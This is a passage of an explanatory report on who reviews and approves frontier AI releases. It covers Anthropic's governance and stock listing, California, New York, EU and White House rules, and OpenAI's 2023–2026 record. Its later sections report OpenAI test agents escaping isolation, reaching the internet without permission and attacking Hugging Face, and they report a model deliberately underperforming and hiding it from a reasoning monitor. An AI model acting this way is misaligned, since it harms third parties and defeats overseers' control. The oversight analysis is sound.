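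Anthropic shares the final, unredacted version of each Risk Report with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version leaves out something important. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance got the unredacted version. They now get one with minimal redactions, because Anthropic decided that some information was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. That concern is reasonable, since a leak could help someone steal or misuse a model. Even 200 readers is far more than most companies allow to see their confidential risk assessments. But the policy doesn't specify who chooses these employees, and they would be a much weaker check if they all worked for the managers whose models the report covers.

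### What outsiders review

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that the officer approved a decision or that a report came out on time, but the review does not cover whether the approval was wise.

In its own 2024 review, Anthropic found that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late. It also found that staff had left basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model out of other evaluations, which could make a dangerous model look weaker than it was. A procedural reviewer would easily notice the missed deadline. The missing techniques matter more, but a reviewer might notice them only if a written procedure required them.

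External reviewers are responsible for judging the substance of a Risk Report, and they publish comments on its evidence, its reasoning and the information withheld from the public. METR's October 2026 review of part of a Risk Report is an early example. Under the policy, two conditions can make an external review compulsory.

The first trigger is a report that covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. This could mean that Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions.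 The officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each make that judgment, so Amodei can't prevent a review by calling the redactions minor.

He and the officer have more influence over whether a model counts as highly capable. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than the company would like. In July it clarified that a model hasn't crossed the current threshold if other factors are slowing research down by as much as AI is speeding it up. This may be a sensible way to define runaway progress, but it could also delay compulsory outside review.

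The second trigger is a request from the trust, which can ask at any time for a review of all or part of a Risk Report, although the review may be private. The trust also has a say in choosing the reviewers, which stops the company from picking friendly ones. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can't be teams that depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation. Critics of biosafety committees for hire worry about the same kind of dependence.

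The timing weakens these reviews. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. In ordinary cases the chief executive and the officer have already decided by then. Anthropic hopes reviews will be finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may require this later. Reviewers can't block a decision, but a critical review would still embarrass Anthropic, since they can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

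### Trustees and the directors they elect

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that being a public benefit corporation doesn't by itself make the company's directors directly accountable to anyone but shareholders. Anthropic therefore created the trust to choose directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust as the company's main innovation and explains that the trust's power comes from a special class of shares.

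Lichtenberg reported that one of the trust's five seats was empty in late October 2026. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine leads a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. The newest trustee is Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national security.

The trustees are the most independent people in Anthropic's oversight system in how they are appointed and in their financial interests. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so executives ordinarily can't remove a trustee who causes trouble. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock listing, describes them as "financially disinterested."

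The trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the prospectus as reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). If they read a Risk Report and concluded that Anthropic should withdraw a model, they could ask for an external review and advise the board to act. If the board did nothing, they could replace the directors they elected, and the new directors could overrule or dismiss the chief executive. This is a serious threat, but it is much too slow and drastic to settle an argument over two more weeks of testing.

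In early October 2026 the trust couldn't count on a majority of the board. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) used the company's certificate of incorporation and announcements to work out who had elected each director.

| Elected by | Directors in early October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one empty seat |
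| Holders of common shares | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei |
| Holders of preferred shares | Yasmin Razavi |

Jay Kreps had held the empty seat until he resigned in May. Without him, the trust's directors had three votes and the other directors had three, and the certificate let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat, so they were partly responsible for the months of delay.

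The board also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its members in late October were Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both, so it had more influence over this committee than over the full board. Neither is an AI researcher, whereas a professor of machine learning chairs OpenAI's equivalent committee. The Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't mention the committee and leaves decisions to the full board.

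The trust may have further powers that the public can't see. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block important company decisions under undisclosed terms. The right that loops found in the certificate is narrower. It entitles the trust to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Any veto would have to come from another document, unless the Journal meant that the trust can block decisions through its directors. Because the trust is supposed to represent the public, loops reasonably wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a related voting agreement, which might limit the trust's choice of directors.

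The trust's powers under the Responsible Scaling Policy are less secure than its right to elect directors. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust, so in principle it could take away the trust's vote on marginal risk even if every trustee objected. A board with a majority of trust-elected directors would probably hesitate to do so.

### What the stock listing changed

Anthropic completed its first sale of shares to the public on 20 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $94 billion in total. The buyers received a share of the profits but almost no control. The prospectus divides Anthropic's stock into five classes.

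| Class | Held by | Votes | Economic rights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
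| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The co-founders also use their single Class F share to decide who gets the board seats that the trust doesn't fill. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the share, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Popular AI notes that McCandlish and Kaplan belong to the group, and Amodei does too. Whenever a co-founder is the Responsible Scaling Officer, both people who approve a Risk Report belong to the group with the most power over shareholder votes.

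Defenders can argue that this makes caution easier. If Anthropic postponed a model for three months and its shares fell by a fifth, investors couldn't vote out the directors. KSL reports that the structure insulates the company from investor pressure so that it can pursue what it considers best for humanity. Popular AI accepts that it could protect long-term research, but objects that it leaves safety decisions to a small group. If the founders rushed a launch, public shareholders couldn't outvote them, and the trust would be the main check.

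The listing has complicated that check. Because Anthropic is a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, it doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. It has used this exemption to give a seat on its nominating committee to Daniela Amodei, who is its president, the chair of its board and the chief executive's sister. The trust still elects its share of the directors, so she presumably has the most influence over the other seats.

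The prospectus also clarified who can overrule the trust. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together could now overrule the trust. Requiring employees' support is a meaningful safeguard, since many joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI. But employees often own shares, so they could lose money if the trust insisted on a long delay.

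The trust should gain power as the founders leave, because their Class F share will eventually disappear, while the trust's share has no expiry date. The board will then split into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. If someone outside the trust got hold of its share, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions.

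Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic eventually, but thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." The trustees' biographies support that description. The prospectus lists AI safety first among their areas of expertise, but none of the four in office in October had built a career in it. Their experience may be enough for choosing directors, which mostly takes good judgment about people. It is less suited to voting on a Risk Report that rests on marginal risk, because the trustees would have to decide whether a competitor's model is as dangerous as Anthropic claims. They could request an external review first, but the policy doesn't require them to, and it gives them no technical staff of their own.

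## What law and the White House accord require, and what Meta, Microsoft and xAI have set up

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote most of the rules that their own reviewers follow. Governments have begun to add others through laws in California and New York, a European code of practice and a White House accord with six companies. The state laws mainly require developers to disclose how they make safety decisions. The European code and the accord also call for some independent oversight, though the code allows other arrangements and the accord is voluntary. None of the four gives an independent body the final say over a release.

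### California: publish a process and follow it

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) puts its main duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. These include how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, how it uses outside assessors, and how its internal governance makes sure staff follow the framework.

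The law does not require reviewers to be independent. A developer could assign the review to outside scientists or to its own head of sales, provided its framework describes the arrangement. But the developer must then follow the framework it has published. If the framework gives a committee a veto and the developer releases a model over the committee's objection, only the state attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, that maximum is 0.02% of a year's revenue.

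A company can also change its framework without the state's permission, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. It could apparently abolish the committee's veto and release the model before publishing the change or explaining it.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It doesn't have to report who approved the release or whether anyone objected.

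The law's whistleblower protection may help internal reviewers more than its rules on frameworks do. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include many staff reviewers. Suppose a member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group warns her manager that a model poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and is then dismissed. If she can show that the warning contributed to her dismissal, OpenAI has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She could also have taken the warning straight to the attorney general. An outside director, such as the chair of OpenAI's safety committee, isn't an employee and doesn't get this protection.

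Large developers must also let these employees report dangers anonymously, and must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. This partly fills the gap in Anthropic's policy, which has no special route for complaints about the chief executive.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles and judged it "foundational but limited." It also asked whether a law centred on disclosure can deal with catastrophic risk. According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*, the case for starting with transparency is that it builds the evidence for later regulation without freezing a valuable technology. That case is weaker for internal review than for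 testing. Developers have to publish test results, so legislators can learn which tests find dangers, but they can't learn which kinds of reviewer stop a bad launch if companies keep reviewers' objections secret.

### New York: a release ban that didn't survive

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

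Removing the ban from the bill weakened internal reviewers' position. Under the original bill, a reviewer could have told the chief executive that a launch would be illegal because the model was too dangerous. Under the amended law, the reviewer can usually object only that a launch would break the company's own framework, which the chief executive may be able to change.

The amended act doesn't require independent reviewers either, but its enforcement is somewhat stronger than California's. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will oversee the developers. The department has relevant experience because bank supervisors are used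 to asking who approved a risk.

### The European code: four duties for different people

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter divides responsibility for risk into four duties.

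| Duty | What it involves | Who holds it in the standard arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run activities such as research or product development |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking their work | At least one executive who doesn't run those activities |
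| Assurance | Telling the overseers whether the process is adequate | Internal audit or an equivalent, with outside help where appropriate |

The code's monitoring rule goes further than anything in the two state laws. Anthropic signed the code, but it wouldn't match the standard arrangement if its only monitor were a Responsible Scaling Officer who, like Jared Kaplan, was also chief science officer. It could fix this by assigning monitoring to another executive, without changing who approves a model.

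A company that adopts the standard arrangement can presume it has met this part of the code. It may allocate the duties differently to suit its structure, so the separation is a strong default but not quite a rule. Under the code, the company also decides whether to release a model. It must first find the systemic risks acceptable, but executives can make that finding while the board committee supervises the process.

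People with these duties must also get suitable staff, money, information and computing power. This would help a part-time committee like OpenAI's. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, has sections on defining responsibilities, allocating resources and promoting a healthy "risk culture". The code's commitment on responsibility has the same three parts.

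The European Commission's AI Office enforces the underlying law, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $5 billion in revenue, 3% would be $150 million. A company that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it complies with the act. The public may see little of the signatories' frameworks, because signatories send the full versions to the AI Office and publish summaries only where that is necessary to deal with the risks.

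### The White House accord: auditors and a board committee

President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon attended but didn't sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The article also cites reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote the draft.

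The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
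3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement, and receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors.

The fourth layer could give directors better information. OpenAI's safety committee gets much of its information through management, whereas under the accord an auditor who found a serious fault would report it to the board committee. The accord also explicitly calls for independence, which neither state law does, but it doesn't appear to define it, so a director whose own company buys a developer's models might count as independent at one signatory and not at another.

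The accord doesn't give the internal team, or any of the other three layers, the right to stop training or hold back a release. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), companies must "empower" the team to make sure that controls work and faults get corrected. Suppose the team discovers, a week before a launch, that the system for detecting cyberattacks misses half of its test cases. The team has to see that the company repairs the system, but the company could launch on time and repair it afterwards. The board committee has a similar duty, and can stop the launch only if the company's own rules allow it to.

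The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The order of the deadlines is also a little odd, because an auditor could start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against.

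The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although its signatories accept that turning its steps into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding." In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) quote him praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the day of the accord that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion."

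A federal task force now follows up on the promises. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it. The commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, so in principle it might act against a developer that advertised an independent auditor and never hired one. Such a case would punish the false claim, so a company that openly dropped its auditor would probably be safe.

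### Who approves a release at Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Meta, Microsoft and xAI each published a safety framework in 2025. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, so some details may have changed.

Meta's framework sorts models by how much they could contribute to a catastrophic cyberattack or a chemical or biological attack. If a model is "high" risk, Meta limits it to a small group of researchers and doesn't release it until safeguards have brought the risk down to "moderate." If a model is "critical" risk, Meta stops developing it. These commitments are firmer than Google's, which no longer mention a pause. But they take effect only once a model has been classified, and Meta leaves that to unnamed senior decision-makers, whom staff and outside experts can advise. A manager who wants to launch a model could therefore stay within the rules by persuading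 the decision-makers that its risk is moderate.

Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, chairs its board and controls most of the shareholder votes. The accord requires Meta to have an independent board committee, but he could vote its members off the board if they opposed him. OpenAI's promises to two states give its committee more protection.

Microsoft is more specific about rank. The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on whether to deploy a model. Staff send the officers a recommendation to deploy, which must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Microsoft hasn't published how far down the company the officers can delegate the decision, which matters because a vice president in the product team would be a very different reviewer from the company's president.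 The framework is also subject to internal audit and board oversight, but neither the auditors nor the directors have to approve a release. Microsoft and OpenAI have also shared a Deployment Safety Board for some joint releases.

Rugaber and colleagues note that xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which makes the Grok models, is now part of SpaceX. This is why the White House listed SpaceX among the companies that agreed to the December deadlines. For the same reason, SB 53 counts xAI's revenue together with SpaceX's, so low revenue of its own would not exempt xAI from the law's main duties.

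xAI's August 2025 framework relies more on numbers than on reviewers. For example, xAI would accept the risk of deploying a model if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on dangerous subjects and was dishonest less than half the time on the MASK test. A fixed number is harder to dispute than a manager's judgment, and outsiders with access to the model could repeat the test. But a model that was dishonest 49% of the time would pass, and xAI chose both the test and the pass mark. The framework assigns "risk owners" to particular dangers but doesn't specify who approves a release or who could overrule the risk owners.

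The three companies have also accepted different outside commitments. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new federal agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let officials look for dangers but don't give them a vote on release.

| | Meta | Microsoft | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a release | Unnamed senior decision-makers | Executive officers for AI governance, or their delegates | Not specified |
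| Role of directors | None specified in the framework | General oversight | None specified in the framework |
| Role of outsiders | Experts may advise | Experts may advise, and the US government can test models | The US government can test models |
| EU code's safety chapter | Declined to sign | Signed | Signed |
| White House accord | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Main facts unpublished | Who the decision-makers are and how they settle disagreements | Who the delegates are and when the board hears of a dispute | Who decides, and who can make an exception to the pass marks |

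### A chief executive who decides alone

Suppose the developer with $5 billion in revenue publishes a framework under which its chief executive reads the safety team's results and decides alone whether to release each model, and she follows it. The safety team can advise her but can't block a release, and no director takes part in the decision.

| Rule | Does the arrangement break it? |
|---|---|
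| SB 53 | No, as long as the framework covers the required subjects and she follows it |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | No, for the same reason |
| EU code, if the company signed it | Her decision alone doesn't, but the company still has to assign oversight, monitoring and assurance to suitable people |
| White House accord, if the company signed it | Her decision alone doesn't, but the company still needs an internal team, an external auditor and an independent board committee |

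She could satisfy the European code by adding a board committee to supervise the risk process, a chief risk officer who doesn't run research, and an internal audit team. The same committee and audit team, with an outside auditor, would mostly satisfy the accord. She would hear more objections, and directors might learn of them, but she could still release the model the same afternoon. If she ignored the accord, the company would face embarrassment and perhaps a meeting with the task force.

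Suppose a competitor publishes a better framework, which requires a panel of independent experts to approve every release, and its chief executive overrules the panel once to meet a launch date. The competitor has broken SB 53 because it failed to follow its own framework, while the company whose chief executive always decides alone has not. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a developer to promise its reviewers as little power as possible in the framework, which California can enforce, and to put any stronger commitments elsewhere.

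## What the reviewers did in practice, 2023 to 2026

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. He returned five days later, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

The four were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist. They accused Altman of not being consistently candid with them, but didn't object to any particular model. Several of those involved testified in the Musk v. Altman trial in 2026. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said Altman would tell "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person," according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI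 trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Altman testified that he hadn't been trying to deceive the board.

Altman prevailed because nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign and Microsoft, the main investor, offered them jobs. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pressed Altman in court about his conditions for returning. According to California Insider, these included removing the original board and vetting a new one with the approval of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Altman said he had returned at the board's invitation. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who stayed on the board, and he now sits on the Safety and Security Committee.

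A law firm that investigated the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive for the company concluded in 2024 that it came from a breakdown in trust, not from worries about product safety or the pace of development. The directors had undisputed legal authority over him but still couldn't keep him out. Anyone on the current committee who is thinking of refusing a launch will probably remember that.

### Launches that reportedly skipped the safety board

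One of the directors' grievances did concern a safety review. In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from the companies' joint Deployment Safety Board, according to Madhyamam Online's summary of an April 2026 New Yorker investigation. McCauley learned of the test informally after a board meeting.

The safety board's rules had no effect here, because the company that wanted the test also controlled the product. According to the summary, Altman hadn't told the directors about the test, but Microsoft kept it from OpenAI's leadership at the time, so it is unclear when he found out. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, a news report on the trial, lists the Indian test among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. Neither account explains whether the safety board tried to stop the test once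 it had started, or whether Microsoft faced any consequences.

A second case is more disputed. According to AI Directory, Murati testified that Altman falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model didn't need to go through the safety board. The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, which Molo contended Altman released without a safety review. Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, thought no board could accept such conduct, but Schizer was giving an opinion on facts Molo had asked him to assume.

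If Murati is right, the reviewers never got to argue the case because somebody else decided it was outside their remit. A reviewing body can protect itself from this only if it decides which cases fall within its remit, or if staff can't launch a model without its written approval.

### Two formal delays

The best evidence that OpenAI's current committee has acted comes from its chair, Zico Kolter. He testified on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models." On many other occasions, he said, it had asked for more information or data before its final review, which also delayed models. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. Not For Private Gain found these passages in the trial transcript.

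Kolter spoke under oath, which makes his account more reliable than a press statement. But the account is short, his own committee was in question, and he didn't identify the models, the dangers, or the length of either delay. His description could fit a two-day wait for a missing test or a two-month wait for a new safeguard.

By then, he had led the committee for about 20 months, and OpenAI had released more than ten models. It isn't clear whether two formal requests in that time were enough. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it asked only for delays they could easily accept. The informal requests may matter more, because a question that delays a launch until somebody answers it works much like a veto.

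Kolter's phrase "final review" also suggests that the committee does much of its work near the end of a model's development. In the earliest known example, from September 2024, the committee reviewed the criteria that OpenAI had used to judge whether its o1 model was fit to launch, and the results of the safety tests. OpenAI had already trained the model by then and was presumably using it.

### The decisions that led to the Hugging Face attack

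Two months after Kolter's testimony, OpenAI models that staff were testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" and concedes that it should never have happened. The table combines OpenAI's timeline with dates that Not For Private Gain took from the company's technical report and other disclosures.

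| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The significance didn't reach the leaders who later handled the July outage |
| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation | They advised that stopping it "was not required" |
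| 4 to 5 July | Agents had overloaded an internal service until it failed | Security staff opened an incident, removed exposed credentials and began repairs |
| 7 July | The leaders in charge didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant | OpenAI resumed the evaluations |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | OpenAI hadn't yet connected the attack to its own models |
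| 19 to 21 July | A security alert led staff to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI began stopping evaluations, told Hugging Face and made its role public |
| After the attack | Managers wanted stronger security and monitoring | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run |
| 28 August | New safety requirements were in place | OpenAI restarted that run |

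On 27 June and again on 7 July, someone at OpenAI had a reason to stop but chose to continue. The second decision is easier to defend because staff had found and fixed a fault. They didn't know how much else was wrong, although another team at the company had seen part of it about six weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as both missing warning signs and failing to act on them.

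During these evaluations, OpenAI had also not been running its usual monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. Leaving the monitors off was a choice about cost and priorities that a safety committee might have questioned if it had known.

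It also seems that no one had clear authority to stop the work. OpenAI listed among its reforms clearer rules on which teams must respond to a warning and "who can stop a run or approve restarting it." Teams that receive the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a considerable improvement on June, when the work continued unless someone argued for stopping it.

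This probably wasn't an isolated lapse. An OpenAI employee told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while," and Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) raised the remark with the company in a letter of 9 September. The same week, Fortune (2026) reported that a different swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki page, an incident the company hadn't disclosed.

### What the committee did about it

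OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review of the incident, and that managers were regularly briefing the committee on the new controls and their effects. A week later, the company added that it would go through the completed review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

All of this came after the attack. No public record shows whether the committee heard about the message board in May, the suspicious activity in June or the outage in July. If it didn't, its power to demand safeguards was useless, because it had no reason to demand any. It would be more troubling if the committee did hear, because directors with a duty to consider only OpenAI's mission would then have let the evaluations continue.

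The committee's explicit power to halt releases wouldn't have helped, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The directors would have had to intervene in an internal test within days.

The directors overseeing the review can't judge all of it impartially, because a full review should also establish whether managers kept their committee informed and whether the committee asked the right questions. Of the outsiders OpenAI brought in, the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate what had happened, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published their own report on the models' behaviour. As OpenAI described their assignments, none of the three was asked to assess the directors.

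It is also unclear who ordered the pause in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) presents it as the company's own decision and doesn't mention the committee. Fortune (2026) called it the first time OpenAI had paused any development because of safety concerns. The directors may have insisted on the pause or learned of it in a briefing. Knowing which happened matters a great deal for judging the committee, and OpenAI could easily clarify it.

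### Four weeks from warning to release

The reviewers faced a more conventional test with OpenAI's Astra model. On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra had Critical hacking abilities, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Staff paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient. It released the model on 3 September, four weeks after its initial finding.

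The Preparedness Framework gives both the advisory group and the committee a role in such decisions, but the posts announcing these steps, including OpenAI's launch-day *Safety overview* (2026), name neither body and attribute each conclusion to "we."

The evidence about Astra was mixed enough to need a serious review. In its favour, Astra seemed much better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. OpenAI built a test, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, in which a model stuck on a very hard task could try to break into the surrounding systems. Sol tried in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

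Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which staff told the model to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions it deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. Astra didn't hide its reasoning this way when it merely knew about the monitor, so the result shows a capability rather than a tendency. Even so, OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that was secretly underperforming. This makes a reviewer's job harder, because the reviewer's decision rests partly on low scores.

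Outside testing was also incomplete because the UK AI Security Institute had limited time with Astra and couldn't finish testing how well monitors would work when the model acts as an agent. A cautious committee might have asked OpenAI to wait for those results. Perhaps Kolter's committee did, and accepted a good reason for going ahead.

Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to clarify how the break-in test related to Astra's training and to warn that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings." These are the caveats a reviewer most needs when a model scores perfectly. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the committee had them before launch or only afterwards, like the public. Paul Christiano, the committee member best equipped to ask about them, joined after the release.

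The company did add one control that works earlier. Before most staff could use Astra as a coding agent, it had to pass an alignment evaluation and then a period of restricted use. A failure blocks internal use automatically, so nobody has to notice a problem and object. How much protection this gives will depend on who sets the pass mark and who can waive it.

### A letter from three dismissed employees

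Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni wrote their letter to the committee and the advisory group in October 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed them. All three had worked on subjects that a safety reviewer depends on. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation and had looked into why Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. Balesni had helped investigate the attack, and Wang had helped lead the programme on safety cases.

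The letter gives only their side, and the accusations have to be inferred from the denials. Korbak and colleagues deny leaking information for a press article about a less monitorable technique in Astra, which they say undermined their own work. Korbak and Balesni say they shared information with outside organizations only as their jobs required, under policies that were still changing. Wang had opened a sensitive email in an executive's account, which she had been given access to for recruiting. She writes that she had already asked IT to remove the access and that she reported the mistake within minutes.

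A company can legitimately dismiss people who mishandle confidential information, and OpenAI may have evidence that contradicts the accounts of those it dismissed. But Balesni says he discussed his work on monitoring with board members as well as executives, so at least one safety researcher could speak directly to directors. Others may now hesitate to do so.

The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor models, and to set clear rules for working with safety organizations. OpenAI brought in outside assessors the following month, but it had promised to do so before the dismissals, so the letter may not have influenced that decision. The committee doesn't appear to have responded publicly.

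OpenAI also broke up the team that had assessed catastrophic risks and moved its work on biology and cybersecurity into the groups that build the systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* offers the sympathetic reading that a central team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on. Analysts who work beside engineers hear about problems sooner, but they also answer to managers with a product to finish. After the events of June, the committee needs analysts who will tell it things that those managers would prefer to handle themselves.

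### Anthropic found its failures by looking back

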